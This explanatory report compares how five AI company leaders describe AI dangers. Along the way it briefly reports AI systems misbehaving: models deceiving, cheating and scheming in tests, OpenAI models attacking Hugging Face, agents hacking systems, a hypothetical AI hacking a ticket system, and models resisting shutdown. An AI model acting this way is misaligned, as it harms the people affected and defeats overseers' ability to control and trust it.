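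In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, made a similar criticism. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private, as Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported. If Coxon is right, public statements are a poor guide to how worried these people are. Hubinger publicly backed Coxon's warning, which makes it harder to dismiss as one person's grievance, but outsiders can't check what executives say in private. When Kent raised the criticism on CBS, Amodei replied that he and Coxon were saying the same thing, according to Long Yue.

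### Critics who call it alarmism

Amodei faced the opposite complaint, that he is a doomer, before any of the 2026 essays appeared. In July 2025, he was in a public dispute with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Fortune (2025) reports that Amodei angrily denied trying to control the AI industry and said that he got "very angry" when people called him a doomer. He cited his father's death as a reason to want AI's benefits quickly, and has since explained that the disease that killed his father became curable only a few years later.

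Some critics doubt Amodei's motives more than his facts. Quartz read the January essay partly as a "positioning statement", in which he warns about a gold rush he is helping to lead and presents Anthropic as the one company that worries publicly. The accusation returned in September, when Hubinger's estimate appeared weeks before the share sale and many people took it for either a blunder or deliberate fear marketing. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) responded that leading figures in AI had said similar things for years. That weakens the idea that Anthropic invented the warning for its investors, but it doesn't show that the warning is correct or rule out that a sincere warning also helps the company's business.

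Yann LeCun, an AI scientist who founded AMI Labs, disputes the danger itself. He considers any estimate of p(doom) a wild guess and thinks AI doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", as quoted in Axios. In the January essay, Amodei cites LeCun as an example of someone who believes AI systems can't go rogue because they have nowhere to get the impulse from. Amodei answers that models have already deceived, cheated and schemed in tests without anyone training them to.

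*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* agrees with Amodei that AI makes this a dangerous time, but calls his view of a contest between good countries and autocracies childish and notes that his January essay never mentions the United Nations. The objection applies to how he presents the seizure of power, because he puts China's rulers at the top of his list of concerns and wants democracies to arm themselves with AI in response.

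Critics of regulation have also used Amodei's caveats. He wrote in January that AI might advance more slowly than he expected and that some risks might never materialize. A commentary on Lawfare, a US site about law and national security, urged legislators to "match his humility" and stressed his wish to spare smaller companies from new rules. Amodei did ask for restraint in regulation at that stage, but by June he wanted the government to have the power to block dangerous models.

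His answer to the charge of alarmism also became blunter over the year. In January he took care to distance himself from doomers. In June he wrote that he warned about job losses so that people could prepare, and had no wish to be a "prophet of doom". He rejected the industry's popular idea that AI needs better marketing, because he thinks the risks the public worries about are real. By September he was accusing the industry of having "lied" about these risks for too long, in the CBS News interview *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). Long Yue reports that he still opposed a ban on superintelligence because it would mean giving up the medical breakthroughs he expects from AI.

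## Google DeepMind: Demis Hassabis's two risks

Hassabis names far fewer dangers than Amodei. He warns of misuse by people with bad intentions and of loss of control, in which increasingly autonomous AI systems do things nobody intended. He has repeated these two concerns in interviews since at least mid-2025, and he rarely says which is worse.

He was chief executive of Google DeepMind for most of that time, until August 5, 2026, when he became the unit's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs daily operations, oversees the Gemini models and reports to Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive. Hassabis was therefore no longer managing those models day to day when he made his statements after that date.

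### The formula from London to Dublin

In June 2025, CNN interviewed Hassabis at the SXSW festival in London, a week after Amodei had warned that AI could wipe out half of entry-level office jobs. Eadicicco and Stewart report in *Google’s DeepMind CEO says there are bigger risks to worry about* that Hassabis was less worried about jobs than about AI in the wrong hands and a lack of guardrails on autonomous models. He called both risks "important, challenging ones". He focused more on misuse that day, asking how developers could keep powerful systems away from bad actors while still letting good actors use them.

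He put the formula most clearly in February 2026, in an interview with Bloomberg Television during an AI summit in India. He said more autonomous systems would be more useful but also more likely to end up "doing things that maybe we didn't intend when we designed them", as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Google DeepMind CEO Warns of AI Risks, Calls for Global Cooperation*. This ties loss of control to a product Google wants to sell. In London, Hassabis had described a "universal AI assistant" that would go everywhere with its users and do their routine paperwork. Such an assistant is a better product if it needs less supervision, but less supervision also gives users fewer chances to catch its mistakes.

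Hassabis shared a stage with Amodei at Davos in January 2026. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, brought up models that had proved capable of deception, then asked Hassabis whether he had become more hopeful or more worried about AI. According to the World Economic Forum transcript, he answered with his usual two risks and didn't mention deception. He called technical safety "a very tractable problem if we have the time and space". He had just said that developers might not have the time, so the remark doesn't downplay the risk.

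The best evidence of Hassabis's emphasis is his July 2026 essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He begins with cybersecurity, where he says AI models already pose challenges, and then turns to nuclear and biological threats, which "may soon emerge". He puts control of "increasingly agentic, recursively self-improving systems" last, as a future problem. Like Amodei in 2023, he orders the dangers by when he expects them. The list takes up two sentences of the roughly 1,300-word essay, nearly half of which describes a new body to test advanced models. Hassabis also leaves out the bad actors he had mentioned before, and writes about threats from AI without saying who would carry them out.

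By October, events had led Hassabis to put more emphasis on loss of control. Speaking at a summit in Dublin on October 14, he described the year's hacking incidents involving AI agents as "early warning shots", according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief warns AI hacks are just the beginning* (2026). He said the incidents had been minor only because the systems weren't yet very powerful, and that major ones could come in the next year or two without more work on security. He wanted AI developers to borrow ideas from biology and the nuclear industry for securing critical systems. In July, he had used the phrase "warning shots" about AI-driven cyber risks in general, but by October he was applying it to systems that had misbehaved on their own.

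### Who is missing from the list

When Hassabis describes the two risks, he blames nobody in the AI industry. The bad actor is an outsider who gets hold of a company's technology, and unintended behavior is an engineering problem. In both cases the developer is the one who can fix the problem, by restricting access or building better safeguards.

Neither of Hassabis's two risks clearly covers a company or government that lawfully controls the most powerful AI and uses it to dominate everyone else. Amodei gave that danger its own category in January 2026 and included AI companies among the possible culprits. A government can be a bad actor too, but Hassabis's formula doesn't help decide which governments are. This is a practical question for Google, which removed a pledge not to use AI for weapons and surveillance from its website in February 2025, as Eadicicco and Stewart note.

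Hassabis came closest to discussing concentration of power in a talk at Stanford in May 2026. Asked about the public's distrust of AI, he said it would be wrong for only a few companies or nations to benefit from it, according to the transcript published by McDowell (2026). His July essay also says everyone should have access to AI's benefits. But people can share in the wealth AI creates and still have no say over who controls AI. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues ranked concentration of power among the five most severe risks, and it is the largest gap in Hassabis's public list.

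Hassabis openly criticizes the industry elsewhere, so it would be unfair to conclude that he designed the formula to protect it. At Stanford, he complained that some of his peers were far too certain in their predictions and suggested that the public might be detecting "ulterior motives" such as raising money. In July, he warned that dangerous biological and nuclear capabilities could reach open models within 18 months, beyond any government's control. That warning suits a company whose leading models are closed, but he also stressed that the major labs' own future models would be dangerous, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

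### Competition and the wish for more time

Hassabis often talks about competition, sometimes unprompted. At Davos, Minton Beddoes asked him about a popular backlash against AI, and he brought up the rivalry between companies and between the United States and China. He also called for minimum safety standards across borders and said that a "slightly slower pace" might be good. Amodei replied that he would prefer Hassabis's longer timeline but that foreign rivals made an enforceable slowdown very hard.

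At Stanford, Hassabis explained the problem as a prisoners' dilemma, in which each party does better by acting selfishly even though all would gain from cooperating. A lab that takes extra time to make a model safer loses ground to one that simply releases its model. He said he would have preferred to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, in a shared research center like CERN, the European physics laboratory. AGI might then have arrived ten years later, but specialized systems such as AlphaFold, his company's program for predicting protein structures, could have delivered medical benefits in the meantime.

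| Occasion | Misuse | Systems acting on their own | Race | Slower pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, June 2025 | Yes | Yes | Not reported | Not reported |
| Davos, January 2026 | Yes | Yes | Between companies and countries | "Slightly slower", with coordination |
| India, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Not reported | Not reported |
| Stanford, May 2026 | In passing | In general terms | At length | Would have accepted AGI ten years later |
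| Essay, July 2026 | Cyber, nuclear and biological threats | Control of self-improving systems | Between companies and countries | Coordinated slowdown "if deemed necessary" |
| Dublin, October 2026 | Not reported | Hacking by AI agents | Not reported | Not reported |

Hassabis discusses the race in the panel, the talk and the essay, where he had room to develop an argument. The three short news reports don't mention it, though journalists may have cut it. He had already raised it at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, where he compared the weak cooperation on AI to that on climate change and said it "doesn't bode well", according to Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025). His two-part formula leaves out competition, but he treats it as a cause of the other dangers, much as Amodei did in September 2026.

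All his remarks about slowing down depend on other companies or countries doing the same. In the same Davos session, he was pleased that Google had recovered its "startup mentality" and was getting used to "shipping our models more and more quickly". The prisoners' dilemma explains how someone can sincerely regret the race and still try to win it, but it also means that Google has so far given up little because of his regret.

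Hassabis publicly wished for a slower pace eight months before Amodei, Altman and Musk backed one in September. At Dublin the following month, he reportedly called for better security, an international body and a certification process that could adapt quickly, but not for a slowdown. He also hadn't signed a letter in which more than 400 scientists called for similar controls, according to InternetUA's *Глава Google DeepMind попередив про загрозу масштабних кібератак за допомогою ШІ* (2026). Not signing is weak evidence of disagreement, since he had published his own detailed plan in July.

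Hassabis discusses jobs mostly when interviewers ask about them. In one such answer, at Davos, he used the phrase "the things that keep me up at night" to refer to the loss of meaning and purpose in a world where AI does most of the work, not to a pandemic or an AI takeover.

### What Google DeepMind's researchers add

The company's technical staff use a longer list. Their April 2025 paper on AGI safety covers four kinds of risk, which *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) summarizes as misuse, misalignment, accidents and structural risks. Its example of misalignment is an AI that, when asked to buy movie tickets, hacks the ticketing system to get seats other people have already taken. Structural risks, such as a race between companies, arise from interactions among many people, organizations and AI systems, so fixing any one of them wouldn't prevent the harm.

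*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concentrates on misuse and misalignment, which correspond closely to Hassabis's pair. DeepMind's researchers expect accidents to cause severe harm less often, because no adversary is involved and ordinary testing works well against them. Structural risks form a much bigger category, and each may need its own remedy. The researchers grouped risks by what could be done about them, so leaving structural risks aside doesn't mean they consider them mild. Hassabis may have chosen the same two risks for the same reason, although he hasn't said so in these interviews.

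Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, told Fortune (2025) that DeepMind's effort was admirable but that much more was needed. He warned of unprecedented social and political upheaval, which better engineering at one company can't prevent.

Google DeepMind's safety framework turns part of this list into tests. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April as version 3.1, sets thresholds of ability beyond which a model could cause severe harm without safeguards. It has four domains:

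- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation
- AI research done by AI, together with misalignment

The framework has changed a good deal since May 2024, when its only line on misalignment was the tentative one that Saeri and colleagues quoted. In September 2025 the company added the risk of models resisting shutdown (Axios, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). The same update added harmful manipulation, the misuse of very persuasive models to change people's beliefs and behavior on a large scale.

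Manipulation is the clearest example of a risk that the company tests for but Hassabis usually leaves out. In his July essay, he recommends watermarking AI-generated images and testing models for deception, but he doesn't list mass persuasion among the dangers. The surveyed experts put false information, a closely related risk, in their top five. A government's use of AI to seize power would count as misuse under the researchers' definition, but the framework has no threshold for that either, except where the government relied on manipulation, weapons or hacking.

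Hassabis discusses competition at length, but the framework mentions structural risks only as something AI-run research might make worse. Yet competition affects the company's own release decisions. When Google DeepMind judges whether a model with dangerous abilities is safe enough to release, it may consider what is already available. If rival models are about as capable and have few safeguards, the framework describes the additional risk from Google's release as "likely low". This is a reasonable way to estimate the effect of one release, but it means a rival's careless release can lower the standard Google has to meet, which is very close to the race to the bottom that Hassabis described at Stanford a month later.

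The company also makes these judgments largely by itself. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the new version as an improvement but criticizes its thin section on governance and its limited accountability to outsiders. Hassabis's proposal for an independent testing body would address that weakness.

### Sundar Pichai's emphasis

Pichai talks about AI mainly as the head of a company that sells it. He said the August reorganization would accelerate progress on AGI and AI innovation, according to Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul*. Hassabis's note to staff about the same changes also praised the company's progress, but added that AGI was close and getting the next steps right was critical for humanity. Readers don't expect a reorganization announcement to list dangers, so Pichai's silence about them there isn't downplaying.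 That silence matters more than it once did, though, because the person who runs Google DeepMind now reports to him.

Hassabis has spoken about catastrophe when asked. On Lex Fridman's podcast in June 2025, he called the underlying risk fairly high but said he was optimistic because he trusted humanity to rise to the challenge. In London that month, he said he hoped more capable AI would convince the world of the need for an agreement. In July 2026, he wrote that solving the technical risks would take time and space, and that "as a field and as a wider society, we aren't doing that".

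## OpenAI, xAI and Meta: how Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg describe the dangers

Altman names about as few dangers as Hassabis, but his list has changed. He named three in July 2025 and two in September 2026, and only loss of control clearly appears both times. Musk estimates the probability of annihilation and has a theory of what would cause it. Zuckerberg has written less about catastrophe than the other four, and mostly when explaining which models Meta will give away.

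### Altman's three categories

On July 22, 2025, Altman described three "scary categories" of risk at a Federal Reserve conference in Washington. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, interviewed him before an audience that included bankers.

In the first category, a bad actor gets superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, before the rest of the world has a version strong enough to defend itself. Altman's examples were a bioweapon, an attack on the power grid and theft from financial institutions (Gross, 2025, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI has life-altering potential*). Much of this danger goes away if defenders get the technology first, so this category also gives OpenAI a reason to keep building.

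The second category is loss of control, which Altman compared to science fiction. Gross reports that Altman thought it possible but that it felt very unlikely.

In the third, AI becomes so much smarter than people, and so much a part of daily life, that they depend on it for decisions they can't understand, even though nobody attacks and no machine rebels. Altman imagined a US president who could do no better than follow ChatGPT's recommendation but couldn't really understand its reasoning. He already saw a mild form of this in young people who let ChatGPT make emotional decisions for them, and he thought it would be dangerous for everyone to live as an AI told them to, even if the advice was excellent. *‘Intelligence too cheap to meter’ is AI’s next frontier, Sam Altman says* (Lichtenberg, 2025) adds that government oversight could weaken in the same way.

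Reporters disagreed about which category worried him most. Gross wrote that it was the third, while Duffy, in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns of an AI ‘fraud crisis’*, wrote that bad actors with superintelligence kept him up at night. Altman put the bad actor first, but his later remarks fit Gross's account better. The economist Tyler Cowen interviewed him in October 2025, and the summary in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025) says that he worried more about accidental persuasion by AI than about an intentional takeover.

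Altman may have put the bad actor first partly because of his audience. Duffy noted that the White House was about to publish its AI plan, and that Altman's example of an American adversary could speak to fears in Washington about China. A warning about dependence on chatbots would have been less useful to OpenAI in Washington. Dependence is the only one of the three dangers that results directly from the success of OpenAI's main product, which the company said had 500 million users that month.

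OpenAI didn't give the third category much weight in its tests either. In April 2025 the company revised its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, and stopped tracking persuasion as a risk category. The persuasion category mostly covered people using a model to manipulate others, so it wouldn't have measured accidental influence very well. But without it, the framework had no category close to the danger Altman described three months later.

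### Altman's two dangers in September 2026

In an interview with Fortune on September 11, 2026, published the next day, Altman put loss of control first. He said that OpenAI's most advanced unreleased models were so powerful that the company shouldn't push much further without progress on alignment and on understanding what a model is doing (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). He called the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's own models the company's biggest single wake-up call (Fortune, 2026, *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns*).

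The order of topics in that interview is weak evidence of his priorities, because it largely followed the week's news. Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and Hubinger's estimate of the extinction risk were only days old. Altman told Fortune that a 10 percent risk of catastrophe was unacceptable. But when asked whether the chance of extinction was 10 percent, he said he didn't know how anyone could make such an estimate, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman Won't Do IPO This Year, Calls AI Extinction Risk 'Unacceptable'* (2026). The two answers are consistent, since he can consider a 10 percent risk unacceptable without knowing the actual risk. Unlike Amodei and Musk, Altman gave no estimate of his own.

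A post Altman published on X that weekend is better evidence. He wrote that AI progress could go very badly if humans lose control of AI, or if one person, company or country gains enormous power through it (Scribner, 2026, *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*). He called the way between these two outcomes a "narrow middle path".

The bad actor, which Altman listed first in July 2025, was no longer a separate category. Some bad actors would fit under concentrated power, such as a dictator who used AI to rule the world, but a small group that released a virus would not. The third category, dependence, seems to have become part of loss of control. On a podcast in November 2026, Altman again put loss of control first and said that people might "intentionally or accidentally" cede the future to far more capable systems and be unable to get it back, as quoted in TechRadar's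 *'We can't get it back'*. That description covers a society that hands over its decisions one at a time because the advice is so good.

In June 2025, six weeks before the Federal Reserve talk, Altman published *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay proposing to solve alignment first, then make superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated with any person, company or country. These steps address the two dangers on his shorter list of September 2026, in the same order. So he had probably held the two-part view all along, and began with attackers when he spoke to bankers and regulators.

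Altman seems to have changed his mind about how likely loss of control is, which in July 2025 felt very unlikely to him. On November 30, 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) quotes him as saying that the limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improved. He also wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrendered human control. He probably would not propose this if he still considered the danger remote.

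At the UN Security Council on September 23, 2026, Altman reversed the order. He warned first that AI could leave power "in too few hands" and then that it could make decisions beyond human understanding or control, as Open Magazine's *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei Urge AI Safeguards at UN* (2026) reports. He followed the same order when he described the bad path open to the world, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). Most of the foreign ministers he was addressing came from countries with no frontier AI company and had good reason to fear being left out. But he still treated loss of control as a serious danger, warning that "We could lose control of the future to AI", a line that Associated Press' *Tech Leaders to UN* (2026) quotes in its opening.

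ABC News reported that Altman and Amodei also both warned about AI getting into the wrong hands, and Open Magazine mentioned biological weapons among the risks the two men outlined. But Amodei has made biology a main concern since 2023, so a joint attribution isn't strong evidence that Altman stressed that risk.

Altman's tone varies more than the list of dangers he names. In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, he said he had waited his whole life for the AI singularity, the point at which AI progress outruns human understanding. He expected it to be "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world", as quoted in ABC7 News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*. About seven weeks later, he told Fortune that safety work had to come before much more capability. He can be optimistic about the outcome and still fear an accident on the way there,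 but someone who heard only the July remark would have had little idea that he considered the attack a wake-up call.

### Musk's estimates

Musk has put a number on disaster several times:

- In March 2024, at the Abundance Summit in California, he said he probably agreed with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that the chance of AI ending humanity was about 10 or 20 percent.
- In October 2024, speaking by video to an investment conference in Riyadh, he gave 10 to 20 percent as the chance that AI "goes bad".
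- In February 2025, he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that there was "only a 20% chance of annihilation", and an 80 percent chance of a good outcome.

Shontell (September 2026) wrote in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* that his estimate had "hovered" between 10 and 20 percent.

Musk's figures are less consistent than they look because they don't all measure the same thing. The first and third are about the end of humanity, while an AI that "goes bad" might do less harm than that. He hasn't explained how he arrives at the figures, and their range did not change while models went from writing short programs to breaking into another company's systems. They are best read as Musk saying that the danger is real but he expects things to turn out well.

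Altman calls a 10 percent risk unacceptable, while Musk has presented a 20 percent chance of annihilation as fairly good odds. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, Musk said that AI would most likely be good for humanity, and that he had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that it wouldn't be because he would at least like to be alive to see it happen. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. He then built xAI, which trains such systems, and in September 2026 he again backed slower development.

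### Musk's case for a truth-seeking AI

Musk differs from other AI executives more on what would cause a catastrophe than on how likely one is. In April 2023 he told the television host Tucker Carlson that other developers were training AI to lie, by which he largely meant training it to be politically correct. He said he would build a "maximum truth-seeking AI", and he announced xAI three months later.

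Musk starts from the premise that people won't be able to command an AI much smarter than they are. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that he found it hard to imagine humans staying in charge once they had only a tiny share of the world's intelligence. In his view, safety then depends on what the AI values. He argues that an AI that values understanding the universe will want to keep humanity around, because a universe with people is more interesting than one without them.

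The other half of Musk's argument is that training an AI to say things that aren't true is dangerous. His favorite example is HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which has orders to take the astronauts to a mysterious monolith and also to keep them from learning about it. In Musk's telling, HAL concludes that it should deliver them dead. His real-world example is Google's Gemini chatbot, which in early 2024 told users that it would be wrong to misgender the celebrity Caitlyn Jenner even to prevent a nuclear war. He reasons that a powerful AI with those priorities might get rid of all people so that nobody could be misgendered.

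Musk's case for "truth-seeking" AI is partly sound, because an AI that never deceived its operators would be much easier to supervise. If "truth-seeking" meant honesty toward the people in charge of the system, most safety researchers would want it too. But Musk's examples are mainly about what a chatbot will say on political subjects, and a model could be blunt about those while hiding its actions on a company's servers.

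The claim that curiosity protects people is much weaker. Biologists find fruit flies fascinating and kill them in enormous numbers. An AI that found humans interesting might keep a few thousand for study, or might run experiments nobody would consent to. Training an AI to believe true things also doesn't determine its goals, because it could have an entirely accurate picture of human suffering and no wish to prevent any of it.

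Musk's approach requires someone to decide what counts as true, and xAI has a poor record on that. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions, which xAI blamed on an unauthorized change to its instructions. In July, after xAI had told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". That same month, users found that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering controversial questions. By Musk's own theory, these failures were dangerous because each involved an AI picking up somebody's ideology, which xAI was founded to avoid.

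### What Musk's theory leaves out

The theory largely leaves out misuse. A truthful AI will accurately explain how to culture a pathogen unless its developers train it to refuse, and refusing has nothing to do with whether the model is honest. The more a company treats chatbot restrictions as a kind of lying, the harder it is to defend the ones that keep dangerous knowledge from attackers.

Users of X, Musk's social network, misused Grok's image tool on a large scale in the winter of 2025–26. They asked it to edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to show them in underwear or sexual poses. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days, including roughly 23,000 that appeared to show children. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok for a time, and regulators in Britain, the European Union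 and California opened investigations. X first limited the feature to paying users and then said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

This harm was far from catastrophic, but it bears on Musk's emphasis on lying and ideology because Grok caused it without either, by doing what its users asked. Musk put the blame on users, saying that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. In January 2026 he also said he was aware of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok, and accused the British government of looking for an excuse for censorship. His account of what had gone wrong left out the company's decision to release an image editor with such weak limits.

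xAI's own safety paper covers more ground than its chief executive does. Its risk management framework of August 2025 deals with malicious use, including biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks, as well as loss of control. To guard against loss of control it relies partly on a test of whether models lie under pressure, which is Musk's idea turned into a measurement. The threshold was lax, though. xAI would accept a model for release if it was dishonest less than half the time on that test.

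### Zuckerberg's 2024 case for open weights

Zuckerberg was skeptical of warnings about AI catastrophe long before Meta had a leading language model. In July 2017 he called people who drummed up doomsday scenarios about AI "pretty irresponsible", and Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited.

He described the dangers most fully seven years later in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, an essay published on July 23, 2024, to accompany Llama 3.1. Meta released that model with open weights, so anyone could download, run and modify it. The essay divides the harms into two kinds. Unintentional harm is damage that a system's operators didn't intend, ranging from bad health advice to a model that copies itself or pursues a goal to humanity's detriment. Intentional harm happens when a bad actor uses a model to hurt people.

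He thought unintentional harm covered most of people's concerns, including the "truly catastrophic science fiction scenarios". He argued that open models should be significantly safer in this respect because many outsiders can examine them. This is his only real discussion of loss of control in the essay. The argument works reasonably well for ordinary defects, which thousands of developers are likely to find, but less so for misalignment. Publishing the weights doesn't show anyone how to work out a model's goals from billions of numbers, and Meta can't recall a model once people have copied it.

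On intentional harm, Zuckerberg distinguished small attackers from large ones. For small attackers, he proposed asking whether a model helps them more than a search engine does. He conceded that individuals might one day use AI to create new kinds of harm, but argued that large institutions with the same open models and more computing power could keep them in check. For states such as China, he argued that keeping models closed would fail because spies could steal a model that fits on a thumb drive.

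Relying on stronger defenders makes sense for spam or fraud, where a big company can filter a small criminal's output. Zuckerberg didn't discuss how biological threats are harder to defend against this way, since a hospital's larger computer is little help once a new virus is spreading.

Zuckerberg stressed the danger of a few companies controlling AI. He wrote that closed models would leave the technology with a small number of big firms and America's adversaries, while startups and universities missed out. He was candid about Meta's interest in open models, describing his frustration at building services within limits set by Apple and noting that Meta, unlike the closed developers, didn't make its money from selling access to models.

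### Personal superintelligence and a change of policy

By July 30, 2025, Zuckerberg was more cautious about openness. In a public letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, he said that Meta had begun to see its AI systems improve themselves, slowly but undeniably, and that superintelligence was in sight. He wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

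Zuckerberg didn't say what the concerns were. The omission is strange because in his 2024 essay, a year earlier, he had classed something close to self-improving systems as science fiction. The letter is more specific about a social danger. He contrasted Meta with others in the industry who, he said, wanted to direct superintelligence centrally toward automating all valuable work, after which humanity would live on a dole. He said Meta would give each person an assistant to pursue their own goals, probably through devices such as smart glasses.

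The danger was roughly the same in both texts, control by a few companies, but the remedy changed. In 2024 people would escape that control by downloading the model, and in 2025 by having a Meta assistant that served them personally. The second remedy is much weaker protection, because someone using an assistant that runs on Meta's servers depends on Meta in a way that the owner of a downloaded model doesn't.

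Zuckerberg gave investors a fuller explanation on an earnings call the same day. He said his thinking hadn't particularly changed, and that Meta had always released some models and kept others. He gave three reasons for holding models back: the new ones were too large for most people to run, sharing them might mainly help competitors, and superintelligence raised different safety concerns. Only the last reason appeared in the public letter.

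Meta acted on the new approach in April 2026, when it released Muse Spark, the first model from its superintelligence lab, without publishing the weights. It said it hoped to open later versions. Meta now decides model by model, a major departure from the 2024 essay, which promised open source as the path forward. Zuckerberg began to acknowledge unspecified new dangers at about the time that Meta had commercial reasons to close its models. That timing doesn't prove the concern insincere, since more capable models are riskier to give away, but he has never named a specific ability that prompted the change.

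Zuckerberg was no more specific in September 2026, when he joined Musk, Amodei, Brockman and other industry leaders at the White House for the signing of a voluntary safety accord. He said the companies had agreed to several layers of auditing and controls, and stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). Brief remarks at a ceremony are weak evidence, but these suggest another change since 2024, when he expected the public to find a model's flaws by examining it. Auditors now have that job, and they examine a closed model on terms the company has agreed to.

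### The five leaders compared

In the table, "stressed" means that the leader put the risk at or near the top of a list, or returned to it at length. "Mentioned" means that the leader named it but gave it less weight, and "minimized" means that the leader called it unlikely, distant or manageable. "Seldom raised" means that the leader mostly leaves the risk out where it would be relevant. A blank cell means that there is too little evidence to judge.

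The table classifies Altman as minimizing job loss only over the long term. He said in December 2025 that he was "not a long-term jobs doomer" but expected a painful adjustment over the next few years (Fortune, 2026). Musk predicts that work will become optional, which is job loss on the largest possible scale, but at an investment forum in November 2025 he presented this as a benefit and compared future work to playing sports.

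Altman told the Security Council that OpenAI wasn't in a race that prevented it from slowing down, and in November he and Brockman described commercial competition as a protection against concentrated power. Musk's fear of ideological AI overlaps with the risk of concentrated power, since a few companies could spread their views through their chatbots. But he presents it mainly as a fault in training, so his cell for concentration of power is blank. Zuckerberg's remarks on misuse are too general to show what he thinks of bioweapons or cyberattacks.

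| Risk | Amodei | Altman | Hassabis | Musk | Zuckerberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bioweapons | Stressed (essay, January 2026) | Mentioned (Gross, July 2025) | Mentioned (essay, July 2026) | | |
| Cyberattacks | Stressed (essay, June 2026) | Mentioned (Gross, July 2025) | Stressed (essay, July 2026) | | |
| Loss of control | Stressed (essay, September 2026) | Stressed (Scribner, September 2026) | Stressed (Dublin summit, October 2026) | Stressed (Rogan podcast, February 2025) | Minimized (open-source essay, July 2024) |
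| Concentration of power | Stressed (essay, January 2026) | Stressed (Scribner, September 2026) | Seldom raised (Stanford talk, May 2026) | | Stressed (open-source essay, July 2024) |
| Job loss | Stressed (essay, January 2026) | Minimized for the long term (Fortune, March 2026) | Mentioned (Davos panel, January 2026) | Minimized (investment forum, November 2025) | Mentioned (superintelligence letter, July 2025) |
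| Competition between companies | Mentioned (essay, September 2026) | Minimized (ABC News, September 2026) | Stressed (Stanford talk, May 2026) | Mentioned (open letter, March 2023) | Seldom raised (superintelligence letter, July 2025) |

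## Bioweapons as the standard example of catastrophe

Amodei is the only one of the five leaders who puts bioweapons near the top of his list of dangers, but other AI executives also use biological attacks to explain how AI could kill people on a vast scale. Altman did so at the Federal Reserve in July 2025. Gross reports that Altman said OpenAI kept trying to "flash the warning lights" and complained that the world wasn't taking the danger seriously. *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (MIT Technology Review Japan, 2026) includes bioweapon design among the end-of-humanity scenarios that heads of AI companies were warning about by September 2026. It also reports that quite a few scientists think existing precautions are enough.

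### Amodei's argument about skill and motive

Amodei set out the reasoning most fully in his January 2026 essay. It runs as follows:

1. Killing on a mass scale takes both the skill and the wish to do it, and very few people have both. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose.
2. AI can supply the skill. Amodei worries less about the facts a model can recite than about its ability to guide an average person through a long process and fix mistakes along the way, as a support technician does with a broken computer.
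3. The number of capable attackers therefore grows, because people who have the wish no longer need years of training.

Amodei accepts that the first premise has exceptions. Bruce Ivins, a US biodefense researcher, seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001, and the Aum Shinrikyo cult killed 14 people with nerve gas in Tokyo in 1995. But he points out that such people are rare, and even they didn't manage to use a contagious agent.

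The conclusion holds even if there are few attackers. Amodei thinks an attack is unlikely to come as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he sees a serious risk of a major attack over several years and millions of users. He also thinks defenders would struggle to respond, because they would have to organize vaccination while the disease spread on its own.

### Whether the information is already public

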